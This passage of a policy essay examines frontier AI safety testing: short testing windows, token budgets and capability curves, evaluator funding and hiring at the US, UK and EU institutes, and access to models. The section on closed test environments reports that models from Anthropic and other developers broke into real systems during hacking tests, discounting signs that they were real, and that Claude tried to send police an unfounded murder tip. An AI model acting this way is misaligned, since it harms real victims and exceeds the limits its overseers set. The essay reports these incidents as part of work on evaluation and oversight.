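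Published testing windows are mostly shorter. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them from developers' and testers' reports, with an AI model doing the research and a person making spot checks:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Published window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
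| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days according to OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the Code's standard. METR received its first version of the model four weeks before release, and the evaluation took three weeks. The list omits models whose testers didn't publish how long they had, so it may not be typical of the industry. Some testing windows have also been longer. Outside experts probed GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in 2024, though this was looser than a formal evaluation.

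Testers have been fairly open about how short testing periods limited their findings. METR reported that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model METR had tested, but that it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities. The American and British government institutes called the findings of their joint test of the full o1 model preliminary and partial (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). Apollo Research, which received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, declined to give any formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Apollo's refusal seems to me the most useful of these responses for a regulator, since nobody can mistake it for a clearance.

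Evaluators with limited time can also rely on the developer. In its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It based this partly on its own tests and the model's written reasoning, and partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected abilities and how well the tests had elicited them. Using such assertions is reasonable in a voluntary evaluation, where the alternative is to ignore relevant information, but they are a weaker basis for enforcing a rule because the enforcer is supposed to check them.

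### When better tests changed the answer

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 shows how a cap can make a model look less capable than it is. Under the 2.5-million cap, the model solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt but did not solve the sixth every time. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

A larger revision comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that measured hacking ability with the help of ten security professionals. With a budget of 2 million tokens, it estimated the 50% time horizon of the best models at about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus then reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, this time with 10 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that the model's time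 horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This method somewhat overstates the effect of the larger budget, because the failed tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens, while the successful ones were not rerun. Still, anyone who had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

An operator needs no special skill to get such gains, because raising the token budget only takes changing a single setting. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted two simulated attacks, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau.

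A model can also change after it is evaluated. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied a newer version, which became the first model to complete both simulated attacks. The first test may have been sound for the version AISI had, but an agency that had cleared the model based on that test would have been relying on an outdated result.

### Reporting a curve

AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with a *capability curve*, which shows how the score changes with the budget:

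score at budget *t* = runs that have succeeded by token *t* ÷ all runs

Evaluators can plot the whole curve from one set of long runs, without separate runs at each budget. If a run with a cap of 50 million tokens first succeeds at 8 million, it counts as a failure at every budget below 8 million and as a success at every budget above. METR notes that an agent might work differently if it knew it had a small budget, so the lower part of the curve is only an approximation. METR also considers a single score good enough where a larger budget makes little difference, as on HealthBench.

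A curve shows whether the tester stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by the growth that remains at the cap:

remaining growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of percentage points a score gains per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as levelling off. If an agent scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the result is about 10, so its score has not levelled off at 63%. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens.

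However, two late successes among 355 runs can change the result. A model counts as level if it gains less than 0.3 percentage points in the last doubling, and with 71 hacking tasks and five runs each, a single successful run adds 0.28 points. A regulator that wrote this test into a standard would need a larger suite or a higher cutoff.

AISI is also trying to define a *minimum informative budget*, the smallest budget at which a low score is good evidence of low ability. To find it, AISI checks whether a model's *reach* has stopped rising with more compute. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, which excludes lucky one-off successes. For an enforcer, this check has an advantage over a fixed token limit, which would soon be out of date.

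But reach can stop rising for reasons other than the limits of the model's ability. The suite may be too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking tasks in every run with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not improve its results on those tasks. The scaffold may also limit the results, since a different one might have kept an agent from repeatedly submitting the same wrong answer. And the two-run rule tends to miss rare abilities that a regulator may care about. If a model succeeds on a task one time in ten, it has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs.

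### Leaving a margin

If a tester cannot afford a better test, a regulator can allow for the error by setting the warning level below the real threshold. The Code requires this in principle. Developers that sign it must apply a safety margin that accounts for underelicitation when they judge whether risks are acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but developers decide its size.

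The studies above give some idea of how wide a margin for hacking might have to be:

| Estimate | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier (80% success) | 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | 14 hours at 50 million | 7 |
| AISI, one recent frontier model (80% success) | 40 minutes at 2.5 million | 4 hours at 50 million | 6 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex (50% success) | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 3.4 |

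If a rule applied to models with a 14-hour time horizon and the agency tested with 2.5 million tokens, it would have to flag any model that scored about 2 hours or more. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a ratio between the two time horizons measured on last year's models would probably be too small for this year's.

A margin this wide will catch some models well below the real threshold, and their developers will object. Without a margin, developers gain from a weak test, but with one they would have a good reason to pay for longer runs and give testers more time, because a more thorough test could justify a narrower margin.

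Some developers already do part of what these proposals call for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave results over five attempts for some of its tests on biological and similar weapons.

### What an attacker can afford

One could object that if few criminals can pay for enormous runs, a rule based on such runs would hold back models for little gain in safety. The Code itself ties elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly matches the resources for elicitation to those of the expected attackers. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this point and wanted it to state what resources it assumes attackers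 have.

I think the principle is right, but it doesn't justify the small budgets common in hacking tests. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which most criminals can afford. An attacker also needs only one target, whereas a tester has to pay for dozens of tasks and several attempts at each, so the tester may well run out of money first. The objection is stronger for projects that take billions of tokens. It also has some merit where the test is easier than a real attack, as in AISI's simulations, which use small networks with no defenders and start the agent inside the network.

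The usual reply is that prices fall quickly, and models that anyone can download make this more pressing. AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on its narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that such models cost a fraction as much, and that users can run them privately, with no data going back to the developer. (AISI made this comparison with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. If the newest closed models gain more from large budgets, the real lag may be longer.)

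The Code partly ensures that test results stay current as prices fall. Developers must update their risk report if the computing available to a model rises materially, and generally every six months for their most capable models. But the six-monthly update is not required if the model's abilities and circumstances have not changed, and a developer could argue that cheaper tokens change neither. Each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. A regulator could ask developers to include a price among these conditions, such as the price per token at which an ordinary criminal could afford a 100-million-token attack. Anyone could then check a public price list to see whether token prices had fallen to that level.

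## Can governments hire enough evaluators?

An agency that decides to test more thoroughly can buy more tokens the same day, but finding more evaluators takes much longer. Evaluators have to invent tasks that resemble real attacks, notice when a scaffold is limiting an agent's performance, and read enough of the logs to tell real solutions from those reached by luck or cheating. People who can do this well can usually also get jobs with the developers they would be checking.

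### Three public testers

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $28 million, mostly for bookkeeping reasons. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of a $10 million loan that covered two fiscal years to get $15 million. For fiscal 2027, IFP reports a White House request of $27 million, with an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.) The extra million appears to be a $947,000 inflation adjustment, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists separately from the expansion.

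CAISI had not received the larger sum by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put its allocation at $10 million a year. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may now have less to spend than in the summer.

A House committee has approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, which is less than the White House asked for. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

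The British institute, AISI, has much more funding than CAISI. In July, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. In November, ABC News put it at about eight times. The two ratios imply similar budgets for AISI because they use different figures for CAISI's funding. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so AISI has roughly £60 million to £67 million a year.

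HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October, worth $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement gives no period for this money, although it lists another item at £10 million per year. The £120 million would nearly triple AISI's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by about half if spread over four.

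Staff counts are confusing because they cover different groups. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked in the AI safety team, 34 in the regulation and compliance team, and the other 73 in four other teams. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants stricter enforcement, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", which probably refers to the compliance team. The total is about four times that number, so the office can look large or small depending on which figure is quoted.

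AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By May 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, if a second-hand report from AI Directory is right. AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's July article. If AISI still had about 250 people then, CAISI had at most about 80, and probably fewer, given its budget.

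| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | about $15 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | roughly $80–90 million a year, before the new £120 million | €46.5 million ($55 million) in initial funding |
| All staff | probably under 80 | about 250 (August 2025) | 145 (July 2026) |
| Technical or safety staff | six small teams | about 90 (August 2025); over 100 (May 2026) | 38 in the safety team (July 2026) |

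The AI Office is the only one of the three that can fine a developer. It has 38 people working on safety, well under half the number AISI has on technical work, and some of the 38 may not be testers.

### What a well-staffed institute would cost

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI would need. It listed the jobs that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI, estimated the staff needed for each, and calculated the cost of two versions of the agency. A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year and run basic tests on new American and foreign models. An equipped one would cost $84 million a year, test more models more often, and work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI.

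The model starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8 for benefits and NIST's running costs, then adds 10% for other overheads. Contracting adds another 10% of the resulting base, and computing adds 8%:

cost per person = $195,200 × 1.8 ≈ $351,000

total = people × $351,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

A total of $84 million therefore pays for about 184 people, and $26 million for 57. IFP also gives the cost of four areas of work, and at $351,000 a head each comes out at almost exactly a whole number of people: 10 to bring expertise into government, 70 to develop evaluations and standards, 39 to run evaluations and monitor the field, and 29 to share findings and deal with industry and other countries. That is 148 people, and the rest of the budget can be worked out from the percentages:

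| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| 148 people in the four areas | $52.0 million |
| About 36 leaders and support staff | $12.7 million |
| Other overheads | $6.5 million |
| Contracting and grants | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $5.7 million |
| Total | $84.0 million |

Staff account for 77% of the budget and computing for 7%. If the computing bill tripled, it would still be under a fifth of the total.

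IFP's figures are slightly inconsistent. It assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would mean 15 to 25 support workers, not 36, and a total of $74 million to $79 million. The difference hardly matters, since the staffing numbers are themselves judgments. IFP based them on conversations with evaluation organizations and on staffing at bodies such as AISI, so a total close to AISI's budget is unsurprising.

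NIST's own request provides a partial check. It asks for 34 new AI positions with its $16 million expansion, or about $472,000 each, while IFP's equipped CAISI works out at about $456,000 a head with everything included. (The agreement is partly built in, because IFP took its multiplier from NIST's accounts.)

Two of IFP's assumptions look too hopeful. It expects that a finished test "can run for many years" before it needs a major update, so the people who build tests can later move to running them. Hacking tests have gone out of date much faster, as Claude Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's longest narrow tasks showed. If test builders have to keep replacing the tests, the 70 people in the largest group will not be free for other work.

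The other assumption is that computing stays at a fixed share of the staff budget however long the tasks become. The $5.7 million computing budget is plenty for hacking tests for now, since running AISI's suite ten times on each of the twenty releases a year in the earlier example would use less than 3% of it. But at the growth rates worked out earlier, the same tests could take anywhere from a third of that budget to more than all of it after two years. Staff may therefore no longer be the main cost of a government institute in 2029, as they are in 2026.

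### The pay gap

CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025 at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. A February 2026 vacancy on the team that tests frontier models, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, offered $121,785 to $197,200. Transformer found in autumn 2025 that recent posts at the EU's AI Office paid $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries.

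Technical workers at the top AI companies "can easily earn" seven-figure packages, according to Transformer, and a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. These packages normally include shares as well as salary. The largest go to a handful of star researchers, so a government evaluator typically gives up less than that. But someone who could earn $1 million at a developer would still take a pay cut of at least 80% to join CAISI.

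A government could afford to close this gap. Paying the 148 people in IFP's four areas $1 million each would add about $119 million a year in salaries, bringing the total to just over $200 million before any extra overheads. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. The obstacles are pay law and the politics of paying an evaluator several times as much as a senior official. IFP notes that NIST already has some legal means of paying senior researchers and team leaders above the ordinary ceiling, though still far less than private companies pay.

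### Who may apply, and how long it takes

CAISI hires only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. The San Francisco office helps because researchers can join without leaving the city where many developers are based. The citizenship rule excludes every foreign researcher, including those who already work on American models at American companies.

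Applicants also face demanding conditions. One CAISI vacancy listed a drug test and a yearly confidential financial disclosure. The new employee may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which NIST dismisses them unless it certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The job can last up to four years without a new competition. NIST could at least fill the post quickly, because it advertised it under an authority for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", which lets it skip the usual ranking of applicants.

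The need for security clearances limits hiring less than one might expect, at least for part of the work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, assigns the center unclassified evaluations. For classified knowledge about weapons, CAISI turns to people who already hold clearances. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that brings in experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

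The AI Office has stricter limits on hiring. Its staff must be citizens of an EU country, and Transformer reports informal pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface added that the pool of European AI specialists is already very small. Many of them leave for the United States, and those who stay in Europe tend to prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

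Governments also recruit from each other. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit. Such moves may improve one institute, but they don't increase the total number of public evaluators.

### Posts without people, and people without posts

The AI Office shows that funding a post does not guarantee it will be filled. In autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. It had 145 the following July. It grew by about two people a month instead of the roughly ten it had planned, though these are net figures, so departures may explain some of the shortfall.

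The empty posts included the lead scientific adviser, who was to evaluate general-purpose models, and the head of the safety unit. Both were still vacant in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser job had closed in December 2024. An office without these people has nobody senior to decide whether a developer's tests were good enough.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. At two net hires a month, filling those posts would take 19 months, until the second half of 2028. If all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people in total. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200.

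The AI Office in Brussels has attracted some good people. Early recruits to its safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Simon Möller from Google, and the office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Slow procedures and narrow eligibility seem to be more of a problem than a complete lack of interest. A legislature can approve 200 posts and still get an agency with 70 people, so the number of filled technical posts is a better measure of capacity than the number approved.

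CAISI has nearly the opposite problem. At the end of September 2026, its careers page listed six teams, all "not hiring at this time", so even qualified Americans who would accept the pay could not apply. The end of the loan may be part of the reason, though the page gives none.

Politics has made the staffing problem worse. The White House removed Collin Burns, a respected researcher formerly at Anthropic, four days after he became CAISI's leader in April. Congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people attribute the removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

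In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three more senior officials would move out of CAISI. Some observers told ABC News that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But Burns's removal gives researchers at the frontier developers, the likeliest recruits, a reason not to apply, because it shows that a person can give up private pay, get through the hiring process, and lose the job within a week because of a former employer.

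### Why AISI hired faster

AISI is the best evidence that a government can build a large technical team. It launched in November 2023 and had about 90 technical staff less than two years later. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. AISI's early hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

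AISI's mission probably explains part of its success in hiring. People are usually said to join because they think the work is important and because they can study models before the public sees them. But the AI Office also has an important mission, arguably a more important one since it enforces a law, and AISI had several other advantages. It could pay more than the normal civil service scale, accept almost any nationality for many technical roles, and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million and had London's AI companies nearby. Nobody has separated these effects, so a government that copies only the mission should not expect the same result.

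A comparison with Brussels suggests that nationality rules and hiring speed deserve particular attention, because a government can change them without spending much. Opening technical jobs to foreigners adds almost nothing to salary costs and immediately enlarges the pool of candidates. This is harder when the job involves state secrets, but much of the work of building a scaffold or checking a software test doesn't involve them.

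AISI's advantage could also fade. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. If early access is one reason people accept lower pay, a longer interruption would hurt recruitment as well as testing.

### Borrowed staff and contractors

An agency that can't hire enough evaluators can borrow some. US law lets CAISI take staff on loan from other agencies, sometimes without reimbursing them, and bring in people from universities and similar bodies on temporary assignments. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. These arrangements work well for rare expertise that CAISI needs only occasionally, such as a specialist in one pathogen. IFP calls them piecemeal and doubts that they could support even the limited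 $26 million version of CAISI. A borrowed expert's home agency still wants them back, and when they leave, they take much of what they have learned about testing with them.

Governments can get around the pay scale by using contractors, because a private firm can pay its staff market rates and charge the government accordingly. IFP's equipped CAISI has $7.1 million a year for contracts and grants. That would buy the work of about 20 people at CAISI's own cost of $351,000 a person, and perhaps far fewer at private rates. The agency also needs enough in-house expertise to write the contract and notice poor work. An office without a head of safety or a scientific adviser would struggle to do either, so contracting out works best for an agency that has already hired some of the experts it needs.

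### Charging the industry

A fee on developers, like the one US drug companies pay, would be a steadier source of money. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, and the agency has used much of the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions, and reviews became much faster. The fee for an application that includes clinical data now exceeds $4 million.

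This happens to be about what an equipped CAISI would have to charge. Dividing $84 million among the twenty yearly releases in the earlier example gives $4.2 million per release, or $16.8 million a year for each of five developers. OpenAI's share would be about 0.3% of the $5 billion it spent on computing for research and development in 2024. New York and Illinois already apply this principle on a smaller scale through their levies.

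Drug companies accept the fee partly because they can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so a faster decision is worth a lot of money to them. An American AI developer can release a model without waiting for CAISI, so it gains little from paying for a faster evaluation. A fee for AI developers would therefore have to be compulsory. It would also need some protection against Congress cutting CAISI's ordinary budget by the same amount.

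Fees do not loosen hiring rules either. The FDA struggled for years to fill scientific posts even with fee income, and in 2016 Congress gave it separate powers to hire scientists more quickly and pay them more. A fee would help most at CAISI, where all six teams have stopped hiring. At the AI Office, it would mainly add unfilled posts until the EU can recruit faster or from a wider pool.

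## What does it take to get access to the models?

An institute with money and staff still needs access to the models it tests. Unless a law or an agreement sets the terms of access, the developer decides how much of a model outsiders can see, which limits what they can learn about it.

### Five levels of access

The lowest level of access is the paid service that any customer can use. A tester can use it to show that a released model will do something harmful, but if the model doesn't, the tester can't tell whether it is refusing or lacks the knowledge. This access also comes too late for testing before release, and the developer can change the model or its filters between runs.

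Some developers give testers a version of the model without safeguards, meaning it has no refusal training or filters. Failures on this version are better evidence of what the model cannot do, and comparing it with the public version shows how effective the safeguards are.

A tester with permission can also fine-tune the model, as someone who stole the weights could. Such testing matters most if the developer guards the weights poorly or plans to publish them.

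Access to a model's internal workings means access to its weights, to the numbers it computes as it processes text, and to the full written reasoning that developers often hide from customers. This access helps evaluators explain why a model failed a task. When an agent gives up on a hacking task, its reasoning may show that it hit a bug in the scaffold, suspected it was being tested, or didn't know what to do. Only the last of these is much evidence that the agent can't do the task.

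Company records and staff can reveal things that testing a model can't, such as what executives knew when they called it safe. But records can't make up for weak tests, so an enforcer who wants to know both what the model can do and how the company behaved also needs access to the model.

### What each side pays

| Access | Cost to the tester | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Tokens at list price | Almost none |
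| Version without safeguards | Tokens, vetted staff, secure accounts | Preparing the version; misuse if it leaks |
| Further training | Processor time, training examples, specialists | Engineers to run or supervise the training |
| Internal workings | Specialists, and a secure site or visits to the developer's | Risk that someone steals the model |
| Records and staff | Weeks of skilled reading, lawyers | Staff time, trade secrets, evidence that may count against it |

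The developer's engineers can easily cost more than the tokens. Suppose two engineers, each paid $1 million a year, spend three weeks helping an outside tester. Their time costs about $115,000, roughly fifteen times the $7,800 that ten passes through AISI's hacking suite would cost at its average price per run. Developers can fairly easily waive the charge for tokens, but helping a tester still takes engineers' time, which is hardest to spare in the weeks before a release.

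Both sides also need lawyers to negotiate who may see the model, how the tester will store the results, and what the tester may publish. A strict confidentiality agreement can bar a tester from telling anyone about a serious finding.

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since every outside copy of a model gives thieves another target. But their own security may be the bigger weakness. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If he is right, giving a copy to a well-guarded government institute adds less risk than a developer might suggest.

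Working on the developer's premises reduces the risk of a leak but slows the tester down. An Illinois rule lets developers insist on this and forbid note-taking. Those conditions are workable for a 40-page safety framework, but they would not have been workable for the 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face inquiry.

### Keeping a test away from real victims

Hacking tests also need a closed environment. The tester gives an agent tools and tells it to break into something, so any connection between the practice network and the internet could let the agent attack a real target.

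In 2026 several developers discovered that their test environments were not closed. Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their own models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

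A model can also cause trouble without hacking anything. Butcher recounts that during testing, Claude tried to send police a tip about an unsolved murder it had no information about. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Cutting off an agent's internet access makes the tests safer but probably less informative. Agents use the internet for ordinary things such as downloading software or looking up a manual, and without it they will fail tasks they could complete outside the test. To avoid underestimating what the agent can do, the tester has to build convincing copies of the sites and software it needs, and keep them up to date. Somebody also has to watch the runs, stop any that go wrong, and check afterwards that nothing got out of the test environment.

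If the model runs on the developer's servers, the tester must keep a connection open from the scaffold to those servers and make sure the agent's tools can't use it. Running the model on the tester's own isolated machines would remove that connection, but the tester would need the weights, which developers are least willing to hand over. Nobody seems to have published a price for a properly closed environment. Much of the cost is presumably skilled labor, which public institutes are already short of.

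The incidents also give developers a reason to be selective about who gets access. A company that has failed to contain its own model can reasonably ask outsiders to prove they would do better before it gives them a version without safeguards. A large institute may be able to prove this, but a small audit firm or university group may not.

### Access by agreement

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it would take legislation to grant that power. Like AISI, CAISI relies on agreements with companies. It announced new ones with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind in May 2026, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). It has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's directives. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

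Developers also benefit from giving access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI's tests before release have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Neither institute can fine a company for what it finds. A developer on good terms with a tester may also lend it an engineer or fix a broken account the same day, while one that expects a fine might do only what its lawyers say it must.

Agreements are less useful to people who aren't party to them. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A state attorney general checking whether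 a developer told the truth can't learn much from tests that remain secret.

A developer can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. The accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is one such arrangement, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Who tests first

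AISI's access depends on the US government as well as the developers. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

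Anthropic appears to have complied. Koopman (2026) reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offered at first only to American organizations, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. White House officials had already signaled in June that there was "zero chance" of exempting Britain from restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Koopman (2026) in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

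The administration reversed the September request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Butcher summarizes. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's director had acknowledged in September that the institute lacked Mythos 5.1, so it may well have gone without that model for longer. Even a 17-day delay is longer than most of the published testing windows described earlier, so it could use up all the time AISI would normally have before a release.

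The dispute did not lead Britain to make access compulsory. AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and AISI published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors warn that AI may advance faster than people's ability to control it, but do not directly address who gets to test the models.

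Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also wants governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The statement mentions another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but he announced no power to compel access.

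### Access by law

The European Commission's AI Office does have such a power. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the four articles of the AI Act that matter here:

- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on a model. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.
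- Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model if those documents are not enough, or if its panel of independent experts issues an alert. It can appoint outside experts and request access through an API (the connection that software uses to send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code.
- Article 93 lets the office require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
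- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 91 covers the company's records and Article 92 covers the model. It is less clear whether the office could demand a version without safeguards or further training. The phrase "other technical means" might cover both, but a developer could contest that, perhaps for longer than the model stays current. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have promised to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Meta has not signed, and Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information.

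The office can also get evidence from staff through a confidential whistleblower channel, as 高 reports. This is the only kind of access in the EU system that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation at all.

The office sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91 on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of it demanding model access under Article 92. CAISI, which has no power to demand information or access, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

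This restraint is partly deliberate. The office prefers informal dialogue with developers, so "in one important way, nothing changes in August", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Limited staff may be another reason. The evaluation unit had only 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

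Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more assertive. He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. It is early to conclude that the power will go unused, though. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against large platforms within months of its online content law taking effect, and that none of those early cases produced a fine in the first year.

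### What money can buy

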